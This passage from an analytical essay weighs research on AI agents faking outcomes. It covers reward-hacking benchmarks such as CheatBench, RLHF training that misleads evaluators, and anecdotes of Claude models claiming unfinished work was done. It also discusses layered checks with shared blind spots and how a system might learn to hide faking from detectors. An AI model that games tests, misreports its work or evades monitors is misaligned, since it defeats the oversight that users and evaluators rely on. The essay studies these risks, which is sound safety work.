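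In most of these cases, the agent takes the answer from somewhere and leaves the test unchanged. The score no longer measures skill, but we learn less from these results about agents that rewrite records or disable checks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, describes a 2024 experiment on this more serious kind of tampering. After training on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, some models rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to do so. They did this in fewer than 1% of cases and under artificial conditions, but further training did not get rid of the behaviour.

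In many CheatBench tasks, honest work can't succeed. According to the appendices, the GeoGuessr checker compares guesses with random coordinates unrelated to the photograph, the jigsaw checker rejects the correct number of pieces, and every valid drawing finishes sixth. Agents aren't told this and may see good work fail repeatedly. In the cost model, honest work then has no chance of success, so an agent can only fake the result or give up.

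Many of CheatBench's rates therefore show how often agents cheat when honest work keeps failing, which may be quite different from how often they cheat in ordinary use. The software engineering tasks are closer to ordinary use because an honest fix is possible. Six of the nine agents cheated on at most 15% of those tasks, but the other three cheated on at least half. Chess and Go can also be won honestly, yet Grok 4.7 cheated in every game.

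### What a short instruction can change

Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the tasks and reran four of the agents. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 47.4% to 2.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 46.0% to 13.1%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%. With a different reminder, to solve the problem itself and submit its own work, Gemini's score was 79.6%, slightly above the original 74.9%.

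The two words must have changed the agent's inclination, perhaps by changing what it thought the user would allow, because they couldn't remove its access to a file or its ability to find one. Most of Astra's cheating apparently depended on nobody having ruled it out. But instructions can also fail badly. In one test in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the rate of reward hacking was 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

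Small changes to the set-up also affect cheating rates. In a separate chess test, the original prompt asked agents to show that they could beat the best chess programs, which is impossible without help. When Phan and colleagues changed the wording to playing "other players", Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%. The rate for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% across nine categories in Meta's own harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and 96.6% in a general-purpose one. A difference of 20 points between two models may therefore have little to do with their capability.

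Agents that said they suspected someone was testing their honesty cheated in 74.6% of cases, compared with 62.3% for the rest. An agent can cheat even after explicitly resolving to be honest. After a checker rejected seven of its protein designs, Claude Opus 5 wrote that using a colleague's work would misrepresent its own abilities, then opened the colleague's file in its next step.

### Older models found fewer openings

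CheatBench also includes a comparison over time. Phan and colleagues ran two older models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four of the same tasks as newer models from the same companies. The older models found fewer of the planted clues and acted on fewer of the ones they found. Roughly speaking:

cheating rate = share of clues found × share of those clues acted on

Suppose an older model finds 50% of the clues and acts on 60% of those, so it cheats 30% of the time. A newer model finds 90% and acts on 80% of those, so it cheats 72% of the time. If the newer model had only become better at finding clues, it would cheat 54% of the time. Finding clues depends mostly on ability, while acting on them depends on inclination and the effort that cheating would save.

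This is CheatBench's best evidence for an upward trend, but it is weak. It includes only two older models, which differ from the newer ones in training as well as capability. The pattern also varies by task. GPT-5 cheated on 5% of the protein designs and Astra on 70%, but in creative writing GPT-5 cheated 95% of the time and Astra 35%.

### A strong model that rarely cheats

Cheating does not simply rise with capability. Claude Opus 5.5 is one of the more capable models tested on CheatBench, yet it has the lowest cheating score. With sycophancy excluded, it cheated about 11% of the time on average, less than a quarter of the 48.8% average for its predecessor, Claude Opus 5.

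Opus 5.5 was presumably no worse than Opus 5 at finding files, so Anthropic's training most likely made it less inclined to use them. The argument's fifth premise assumes that this doesn't happen. Developers can evidently strengthen a model's aversion to faking, at least for the kinds of cheating in CheatBench.

The aversion has limits, as Opus 5.5 still went for the planted proof in 62% of the mathematics tasks. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted. A low score also doesn't show whether cheating has become easier, because a model can be very good at cheating and still decline to do it.

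Other benchmarks contain similar exceptions. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 were almost equally good at the tasks, with success rates of 88.5% and 87.9%. On the standard tasks, o3 exploited loopholes in 11.8% of runs and Opus 4.5 in none. Models that are about equally capable can therefore differ greatly in how inclined they are to exploit loopholes.

Roth and colleagues report how often 12 models cheated across 21 games and how often they won without cheating, a rough measure of honest skill. The correlation between the two rates is only about 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It falls below 0.1 without the weakest player, Google's Gemma 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest honest win rate and one of the lowest cheating rates, 9.5%.

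That low rate did not hold on a different kind of task. *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked seven agents to build programs that predict values from data, and put shortcuts in the data. In one task, the same sources, such as individual users, appear in both the training data and the public test. The agent can look up a user's earlier values instead of learning a general pattern, which gives an excellent public score but fails on a hidden test with new users. Sonnet 4.6 hacked in 69.4% of its BaitBench runs, and the average for all seven agents was 57.1%. These figures include some ordinary overfitting, in which a program unintentionally matches the public test too closely. But in six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the hacking runs contained signs that the agent had recognised the shortcut.

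Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the lowest cheating rate in BaitBench, 20.8%, partly because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. In the runs where it engaged with the task, its rate was 46.8%. A low cheating rate can come from weak ability as well as from good values.

### Making honest work harder

Several of these studies also vary how hard a task is while keeping the model the same. They show whether a model cheats more when the task is harder, but not how cheating changes as models improve.

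*Reward Hacking Benchmark* has a hard version of each task, with more data, tighter limits and more checks, but the same loopholes. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls (single actions such as running a command) on the standard version and 23 on the hard one. All 13 models cheated more on the hard version. The cheating rate rose from 0% to 1.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. In one standard task, an honest search through a log took about eight tool calls, while o3 used two to copy the answers from one of the grader's files.

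Roth and colleagues tested the two kinds of difficulty in separate experiments. Most models cheated more when the games were harder, for instance when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six, but models cheated less when the answer was harder to reach. The easiest level gave the location of the file containing the answer in the prompt, while the hardest encrypted the file and hid it among decoys, with the key in another folder. Two of the five models cheated every time at the easiest level and never at any of the others.

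These results support the basic logic of the cost model, since agents cheat more when honest work is harder and less when cheating is harder. But honest work is also more likely to fail when it is harder, so the experiments don't show whether agents cheat to save effort or to avoid failure.

Access matters at least as much as capability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that protecting the grading files and tightening the checks cut the cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and hardly changed the success rate (83.2% before, 82.8% after). More capable agents that are also given wider permissions may therefore cheat more, even if they are no more inclined to cheat.

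Greater capability and greater task difficulty can also have opposite effects on reward hacking. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, each with two sets of tests. The agents could see the first set, which checks features one at a time. A hidden set checks whether the features work together. An agent that passes 100% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 points, which Zhao and colleagues treat as reward hacking.

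Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, and stronger models had smaller gaps. But the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. If people give better models bigger jobs, the gap could stay the same or widen.

However, the gap is a crude measure of faking. An honest programmer whose features don't work together will also produce a gap, and weaker models make more such mistakes. Some cases were clearly deliberate, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that just memorised the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues' results support the claim that stronger models do better work more than they support the claim that those models are less willing to cheat.

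### When cheating distorts the measure of capability

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard tools. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a software task would take a human if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure reliable.

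If cheating raises a model's capability score, the models that cheat most will look the most capable, and a chart of cheating against capability will show an upward trend that the cheating created. A fair comparison needs a measure of capability that the models could not have faked.

In 2026, AI companies also reported that agents had tried to evade monitoring, broken out of test environments and, in one case, breached another company's systems. These incidents show that current agents can interfere with the people and systems overseeing them, but we can't calculate a rate or a trend without knowing how often agents had the opportunity and didn't take it.

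METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If future models misbehave much less, METR might worry more, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. For the same reason, lower measured cheating, including Opus 5.5's low score, may not mean that models cheat less.

### How to measure the price of a fake

None of these studies measures how the effort needed for a successful fake compares with the effort needed for honest success as models become more capable, which is the argument's main subject. The benchmarks record whether an agent cheated. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also counts the steps in successful honest runs, but it gives no matching figure for successful fakes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions exploratory work on measuring how well models can reason about tampering with evaluations, which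 would help measure their ability to fake outcomes but not the effort it takes.

An experiment could compare the effort a model needs to fake a good outcome with the effort it needs to produce one. Researchers would give the same tasks to several models of increasing size from one family, all with the same training method and tools, under three conditions. In the first, shortcuts are blocked, so the model has to do the work. In the second, which runs in a sealed test environment, researchers ask the model to win the evaluator's approval without doing the work. In the third, the model can choose either approach. The same evaluator would judge every attempt, and a separate check that the model can't reach would establish what it did.

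The cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose the results for two models look like this:

| Model | Honest attempt | Honest success rate | Cost per honest success | Fake attempt | Fake success rate | Cost per successful fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | $10 | 20% | $50 | $6 | 10% | $60 |
| Larger | $8 | 80% | $10 | $4 | 50% | $8 |

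Faking used to cost 20% more than honest work and now costs 20% less, as the argument predicts. But it saves only $2, so even a small risk of a penalty could make it a bad choice. Existing benchmarks would not show the change in relative cost or the size of the saving.

Some of the tasks would need a physical floor, such as the three days a bacterial culture might take to grow. Nearly all benchmarks so far consist of computer work, which has little or no floor. If the argument is right, faking will gain its largest advantage on the tasks with the highest floor.

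The second condition would need versions of the models that haven't been trained to refuse such requests, because a refusal would otherwise look like inability. The third would use the ordinary versions and measure how inclined they are to fake. If a model does the honest work when faking it would have saved the model $30 and carried no penalty, its aversion to faking is worth at least $30. Repeating this with larger savings would show how much it takes to get the model to fake the work, and whether that amount rises or falls as models become more capable.

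## Do more capable AI systems persuade evaluators more easily?

An AI system can tamper only with what it has access to, but almost any system can try to persuade people, because somebody usually reads what it writes. A chatbot might persuade a voter that the state should own the railways, or persuade a manager that a broken program works. Most experiments test the first kind of persuasion, but the argument about faking is about the second.

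A persuaded voter hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since the case for state railways may be a good one and there is no agreed answer to check it against. The manager, however, now believes something false. Managers also have defences that voters in an experiment lack, since they can run the program and they lose something if they get it wrong. But training adapts a model to whoever scores its work, not to a random voter. Success with voters is therefore weak evidence about how often AI systems get bad work approved.

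### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, opinions moved 9.4 points further than in a control group. The table shows how much various changes increased the effect.

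| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Using a reward model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations (open models) | 0.3, which could be chance |
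| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when all the models had the same further training. Among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. The two versions of GPT-4o, released less than eight months apart, apparently differed only in their further training. At a rate of 1.6 points per tenfold increase in computing power, a developer would need about 160 times as much computing power to match the later version's gain over the earlier one.

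A reward model is a separate model that learns to predict how people will respond to a reply, in this case how far it will shift their opinion. Using one made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training aimed at persuasion can therefore make a model persuasive without much general capability. Developers who use human-feedback training aren't aiming at persuasion, but many of them also use reward models, which predict what people will approve of.

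The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims, but those claims were less accurate. About 81% of all claims in the study were accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when its instructions emphasised facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The share of its claims that were accurate was also 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's.

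The models apparently persuaded people by making many claims, and when they made more, more of them were wrong. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Making many claims causes problems for an evaluator even if the system does not intend to deceive, because a long list of confident claims takes a long time to check.

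### Is there a ceiling?

An earlier experiment seemed to have found a limit to how much more persuasive models become as they get bigger. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write messages on ten American political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Their small advantage seemed to come from staying coherent and on topic. According to Bocconi University's summary, the best models had already mastered this, so making them bigger didn't help much.

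But this limit may apply more to short messages than to persuasion in general. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message.

Tests of newer models show large effects but no clear link to capability. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models released in 2025. Conversations with the models raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 14 for a campaign video. An earlier study had found no significant difference between an older Claude model and human campaigning, and Chen and colleagues attribute the change to recent gains in general capability. However, the video lasted at most a minute, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words and could answer objections.

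The differences between models also depended heavily on instructions. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion the most, by 19 points, and Grok 4 the least, by 12. An instruction to rely on information cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11, a bigger difference than the one between Claude and Grok. The same instruction had worked well in the 2025 experiments, so it doesn't reliably make models more persuasive.

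AI can be more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI moved opinion 4.6 points further. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking with a professional fundraiser raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking with AI raised it by 21p.

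The AI lost its advantage over debaters, even those who had practised against it, when the researchers limited it to human speed and messages of about 50 words. Removing these limits raised the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 12 to about 37 and made it 4.2 points more persuasive. If the claims explain the whole difference, tripling them adds about 4 points, and gaining another 4 would mean tripling them again, to more than 110, which few people would read in a quarter of an hour. The AI already replies in under a second, so writing faster won't help much, and further gains would probably have to come from better claims rather than more of them.

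The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. This protects voters more than evaluators, who may have to approve a piece of work only once.

The participants were poor at spotting false claims. How often their partner was wrong barely correlated (0.05) with whether they felt it had lied or made things up. But they were chatting for a survey and had little reason to look anything up, whereas an evaluator can have the time and tools to check.

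### Telling evaluators what they want to hear

In most of this research, researchers tell the model to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) points out that such studies overlook everyday conversations, where the model has no such instruction. A system that wins approval for bad work would usually be persuading its evaluators without being told to.

Sycophancy is the best-known example. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan and the chatbot calls it brilliant. The user already liked the plan, so their opinion of it may hardly change. But they think better of the chatbot's answer and rate it highly, even though it gave them no useful advice. GPT-4o's April 2025 update had this problem on a large scale.

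Training can encourage flattery even when no user is present. If people tend to prefer agreeable answers, a reward model that learns from their choices will score those answers higher, and the model being trained can exploit this. Researchers at Anthropic count exploiting a reward model's biases as reward hacking and say it contributes to sycophancy.

Flattery takes little skill, since users often reveal what they want to hear. A weak model can flatter users about as easily as a strong one, although the strong model's flattery may be subtler. Willingness to tamper doesn't seem to predict flattery. In CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 had nearly identical sycophancy scores despite being at opposite ends of the overall ranking.

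### Approval without accuracy

Researchers can only tell whether a system is fooling its evaluators if they know which of its answers are wrong. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and evaluators approve 70% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is 55%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that evaluators approve 60% of them, the overall rate rises to 65% even though half of the answers are still wrong.

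*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this effect in a study with human evaluators. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests.

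Wen and colleagues trained the models on rewards meant to resemble human judgement. For reading, they tried one reward model based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and another based on judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a trial run had mostly written a few simple tests. The table shows how the evaluators' judgements changed after training.

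| Task and reward | Change in approval rate | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the result there isn't due to the model failing on different questions.

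After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The programs became harder to read. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less often.

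### Nine-tenths of the story missing

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report serious problems they found in this work's code when they set out to build on it. During training, the code cut each story to its first 482 tokens (pieces of words), although the average story has about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

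Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward. At first they got the original result, with the reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. Then they gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

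The critics didn't repeat the human evaluations, rerun the other version of the reading task, or retrain the programming model, although the code cut off around a third of that model's task descriptions. They also accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people. Wen and colleagues responded that they limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators often can't read everything. This is a reasonable defence of limiting what the reward model sees, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the questions should see only a tenth of the story.

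Together, the two results fit the claim in "When is faking the cheaper option?" that faking has the greatest advantage when honest work can't succeed. Wen and colleagues' reading model usually couldn't find the right answer. Once it could, training improved its accuracy. The original study shows what happens when honest success is nearly impossible and the evaluator can't check the answer. It didn't compare models of different capability, so it can't show that better models mislead people more. The rerun used a better model and got a more honest result, but it also changed the instructions, so we can't attribute the improvement to capability.

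### Work that seems better than it is

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks AI systems are improving faster at making their work seem good than at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check. He makes this claim in his April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, and his evidence is mostly his own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

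Greenblatt sees the problem mainly on large or difficult tasks, tasks outside ordinary software engineering, and tasks that a program can't easily check. The models stop early and claim to have finished, play down problems, and sometimes cheat without clearly saying so. On some kinds of very hard tasks, he has seen Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. He expects people who work closely with an AI on ordinary programming to run into this much less.

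In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled simultaneous jobs. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. In its report, it called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't. Another time, a script for setting up new computers failed with error messages, but the model reported that the job was done.

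Greenblatt tried several fixes. He gave the models a checklist and set up the software so that they could stop only after writing a sentence declaring that they had completed it. Sometimes they wrote the sentence without completing the checklist. A combination of measures that he tailored to the problem solved about 80% of one part of it and 50% of another.

Greenblatt also used other copies of the AI as reviewers, and they assessed simple work reasonably well. But when a model launched its own reviewer, its instructions sometimes made the review more lenient. Some reports convinced reviewers that a model had succeeded when it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer was looking for that exact kind of cheating. Reviewers often missed cheating if their instructions didn't mention it. Their scores could also be a poor guide to progress, partly because runs that cheated got less done but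 looked better. In one project, Greenblatt asked a model to combine several approaches to a problem. The model knew that one of them was blatant cheating but didn't clearly mention it until he asked, after he had wasted time improving the combination.

Greenblatt suspects that training has given the models habits that make work look successful, because graders couldn't reliably tell good work from bad on tasks that are hard to check. He doesn't think the models are carrying out a plan to deceive. The problem he describes is Cotra's concern on a smaller scale, without the strategic awareness she imagined.

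This is one person's experience, and he acknowledges its limits. He uses AI in unusual ways, often leaving it to work alone on tasks at the edge of its ability. His work also changed around the time Opus 4.6 came out, which makes it hard to compare the two models. He thinks Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly unfinished, mostly because it can process more text at once, but he also saw it cheat more. He had started giving it tasks that make cheating more likely, so the increase may not reflect a change in the model.

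The trend is especially hard to establish from experience. Suppose one model's work looks worth 50 out of 100 but is really worth 40, and a later model's work looks worth 80 but is really worth 60. The gap has doubled from 10 to 20, as we would expect if Greenblatt is right. But if the later model also had harder tasks, the gap might not have grown on the original ones. Greenblatt didn't score appearance or quality over time, so his account is better evidence that the gap exists than that it is growing.

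Other users have had similar experiences. A physicist who wrote a paper with Claude found that it had adjusted parameters to make graphs match and smoothed a curve to make it look nicer. A programmer complained that Opus 4.6 broke working code several times a week and then said the test had already been failing. But people with such stories are more likely to respond to an essay like Greenblatt's, so we can't judge from their stories how common the problem is. Some people also told Greenblatt that overselling is less of a problem with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

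### Did the model know?

A reader commenting on the Redwood Research essay asked how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't judge it accurately. Both would submit bad work with a confident report. Greater capability should help if the models lack judgement, but if training has taught them to hide flaws, better judgement could help them work out which flaws an evaluator will miss.

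Greenblatt's best evidence that the cause isn't a lack of judgement is that the models often admit the problem as soon as he asks. The model that set up the computers had seen the error messages it needed to write an honest report. But an admission may not show what the model had worked out earlier, because a question can prompt it to check its work for the first time or give it a hint. Greenblatt mentions a model that took a request to look for issues as a sign that there was one, and kept asking him where it was.

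One way to test this is to ask a model the same question about finished and unfinished work. Suppose it admits to gaps in 90% of its unfinished jobs. If it also reports gaps in 85% of its finished jobs, it is mostly reacting to the question. If it reports them in only 10%, it can tell the difference, and something else must explain why it first claimed the unfinished jobs were done.

A model that simply couldn't judge its work should sometimes think it had failed when it had succeeded. But Greenblatt almost never sees a model express doubt about the quality of its work. This suggests that training rewarded confidence, although a model could also be overconfident without having learned to hide anything.

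Poor judgement probably explains some of his cases. He describes the AI reviewers as surprisingly gullible, and says a model that relaxes the requirements of a hard task without saying so may partly have misunderstood them. He accepts that he often can't tell whether poor judgement or intent is the cause. Intent matters less to the person relying on the work, who may approve a bad result either way.

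### Greenblatt's predictions

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year, by April 2027, the behaviour he describes would be greatly reduced or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using AI. He gave about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear by then. Both predictions allow for harder tasks as AI improves. He thinks similar problems are very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it. Companies lose customers when a coding assistant leaves work unfinished, but they have less incentive to fix flaws that customers can't see.

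Newer models show some early signs of improvement. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.7, released soon after the essay, was better in many of these respects. Claude Opus 5.5's low cheating rate in CheatBench is also encouraging, but that benchmark mostly measures whether a model takes a forbidden shortcut, not whether it exaggerates what it has done. Greenblatt warns against comparing models on a fixed set of tasks, because he sees the worst behaviour at the limit of what a model can do, which rises as models become more capable.

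The evidence so far is mixed for work that is very hard to check. The AI-written research papers that Kapoor and colleagues' reviewers rejected were poor, as Greenblatt would expect, but the agents failed to make them look good.

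## Does the risk of being caught make faking too costly?

The second main reply to the argument is that even if faking takes little effort, someone may discover the fake at any time afterwards, and the faker may then lose far more than it saved. For example, an agent that persuades a reviewer to approve a broken program keeps that approval only until somebody runs the program.

### Keeping a fake going

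When burglaries really fall, the police record fewer of them, insurers pay fewer claims, and fewer people tell survey researchers about a break-in. A commander who relabels burglaries changes only the police figures. To fool someone who compares all three sources, the commander would also have to alter the insurers' files and the survey answers, and do it again next year. Each new source makes a fake harder to maintain without adding work for an honest commander.

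The longer a fake has to last, the more likely it also is to be discovered. If people have a 10% chance of discovering a fake each year, it has a 48% chance of lasting seven years and a 12% chance of lasting twenty. The faker also cannot know which instruments people will have by then, or what they will think to ask.

A system caught faking can also lose future work. With the starting numbers in "When is faking the cheaper option?", faking stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches 30%. Suppose the system would also lose its next 20 jobs, each worth 50 to it. The loss from getting caught rises from 200 to 1,200, and a 5% chance of discovery is then enough to make honest work the better option. An evaluator can achieve this without being cleverer than the system, as long as the fake leaves traces and the system has a lot to lose.

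### Three checks, or one check three times

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, analyses AI agents that work for the same person for months, much as an economist would analyse employees. Suppose check number k catches a false claim with probability sₖ, and there are K checks, each independent of the others. A false claim then gets past all of them with probability:

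(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_K)

If three independent checks each catch half of all fakes, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of fakes get past all three. With ten such checks, about one fake in a thousand gets through.

Su presents this product as an upper limit on the "gaming rate", the share of claimed successes that are false, but the proof supports only a limit on the share of false claims that get through. Suppose an agent claims 1,000 successes, of which 800 are false. Three independent checks that each catch half of the false claims would pass 100 of them, along with the 200 true ones. A third of the accepted claims would then be false, even though the checks caught seven out of every eight false claims.

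Su assumes that the checks are independent, that a detected fake earns nothing, and that an undetected fake earns the same reward as a real success. Su also takes the chance of detection as given, so the agent can't lower it by adapting to the checks. Su acknowledges this last simplification and leaves a fuller treatment to future work.

It is hard to make checks independent. If three checks all catch the same half of the fakes, they let through 50%, as one check would. Partial overlap in what they miss also makes extra checks less useful. Suppose 20% of possible fakes are invisible to every check, and each check independently catches half of the rest. Three checks then let through 30%, and adding more checks can't bring that below 20%.

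Even these figures assume that the faker chooses its fakes at random. A system that knows where the blind spot is can choose fakes that fall within it and pass every time. Adding checks therefore deters a system that doesn't know the blind spot much more than one that does.

### Volkswagen's seven years

Volkswagen's emissions fraud shows how a shared blind spot can protect a fake for years. The company sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including 482,000 in the United States, according to *After the NOx Particulates Settle, Everyone Loses* (The Truth About Cars, 2015).

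The Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *Taking stock of the VW settlement agreement* explains that American regulators repeated some of the manufacturers' tests in their own laboratories and did extra testing when a company introduced new technology. But all these tests took place in laboratories, where the software could detect them. The diesel Jetta passed easily in 2009, and Volkswagen went on selling cars with the software for seven years.

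Researchers from the International Council on Clean Transportation exposed the fraud by testing cars on the road. Volkswagen tried to cover it up for more than a year, then admitted in early September 2015 that it had used the software since the 2009 model year, according to a regulator's letter that Warranty Week (2015) quotes. Regulators then added their own tests under realistic driving conditions and soon found similar software in a larger Audi.

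By late September 2015, Volkswagen's market value had fallen by almost $28 billion, or about 30% (Fortune, 2015). In June 2016 it agreed to a settlement of $14.7 billion, roughly $29,000 per car, not including civil or criminal penalties. The money was meant to compensate owners, promote electric vehicles and clean up the excess pollution. The deal included buybacks because many of the cars would have cost too much to repair. Green Car Reports noted that fitting proper equipment to 325,000 of the older ones might cost more than the cars were worth.

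Volkswagen's emissions cheating is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that large penalties deter faking. The law allowed fines of up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion in total, but regulators had never come close to imposing fines that large. By the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's count, settlements in earlier similar cases averaged just under $160 per vehicle. Using the $770 its table gives for one of them would raise the average to about $290, still only a hundredth of what Volkswagen paid per vehicle.

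Volkswagen's managers repeatedly rejected better emissions equipment because of its cost. Suppose the equipment would have added $300 to the cost of each car. If getting caught had cost $160 per car, cheating would have saved money even if discovery had been certain. If getting caught had cost $29,000 per car, cheating would have saved money only if the chance of discovery was below about 1%.

Volkswagen apparently thought that discovery was unlikely and that any penalty would be manageable. In April 2016, seven months after the admission, it still predicted modest penalties in its annual report. So it badly underestimated the expected penalty rather than knowingly accepting a large one, and it did so partly because regulators had given it good reason to expect a smaller one.

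A better forecaster might have foreseen the road tests and either stayed honest or written software that could cope with them. Greater capability could make deterrence work better or worse. We can't tell from the historical record which effect is stronger, because we mostly hear about the frauds that failed.

### Learning to behave or learning to hide

A company fined for fraud can become honest or hide its next fraud better. An AI system penalized for faking during training may likewise become honest or get better at hiding it. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) described a series of fakes that could survive increasingly thorough evaluation. A system might flatter people, write code that tricks their simple tests, forge the logs they read later, or replace the program they use to connect to a server so that they can't find out what happened.

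If the system breaks a server, and people notice and give it a low reward, training might teach it to stop misbehaving or to make sure that nobody ever gives its misbehaviour a low reward. Either lesson would avoid the penalty. Christiano described the two possibilities as a fork, an image he credited to Cotra, and said it was "very unclear which one gradient descent gets you to". Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training.

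Christiano also thought that people might not see a steady progression from small fakes to large ones. Once a system can predict that people will respond to bad behaviour by checking more carefully, it will avoid any fake they are likely to find. People would then see its behaviour improve whether it had learned not to fake outcomes or only not to get caught. But he expected that if the problem was real, experiments would probably give clear evidence of it in advance.

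### When the detector misses one lie in four

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested directly whether training with a lie detector makes a model honest or teaches it to evade the detector. They created about 65,000 conversations in which a model has information it could hide, each with a truthful answer and a lie. In one, an educational app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

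Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector on 5% of the conversations. The detector runs an answer through the original model and looks for signs of lying in that model's internal activity. They then trained models on preferences based on these scores: 2 for a lie the detector misses, 1 for the truth, and −1 for a lie it catches.

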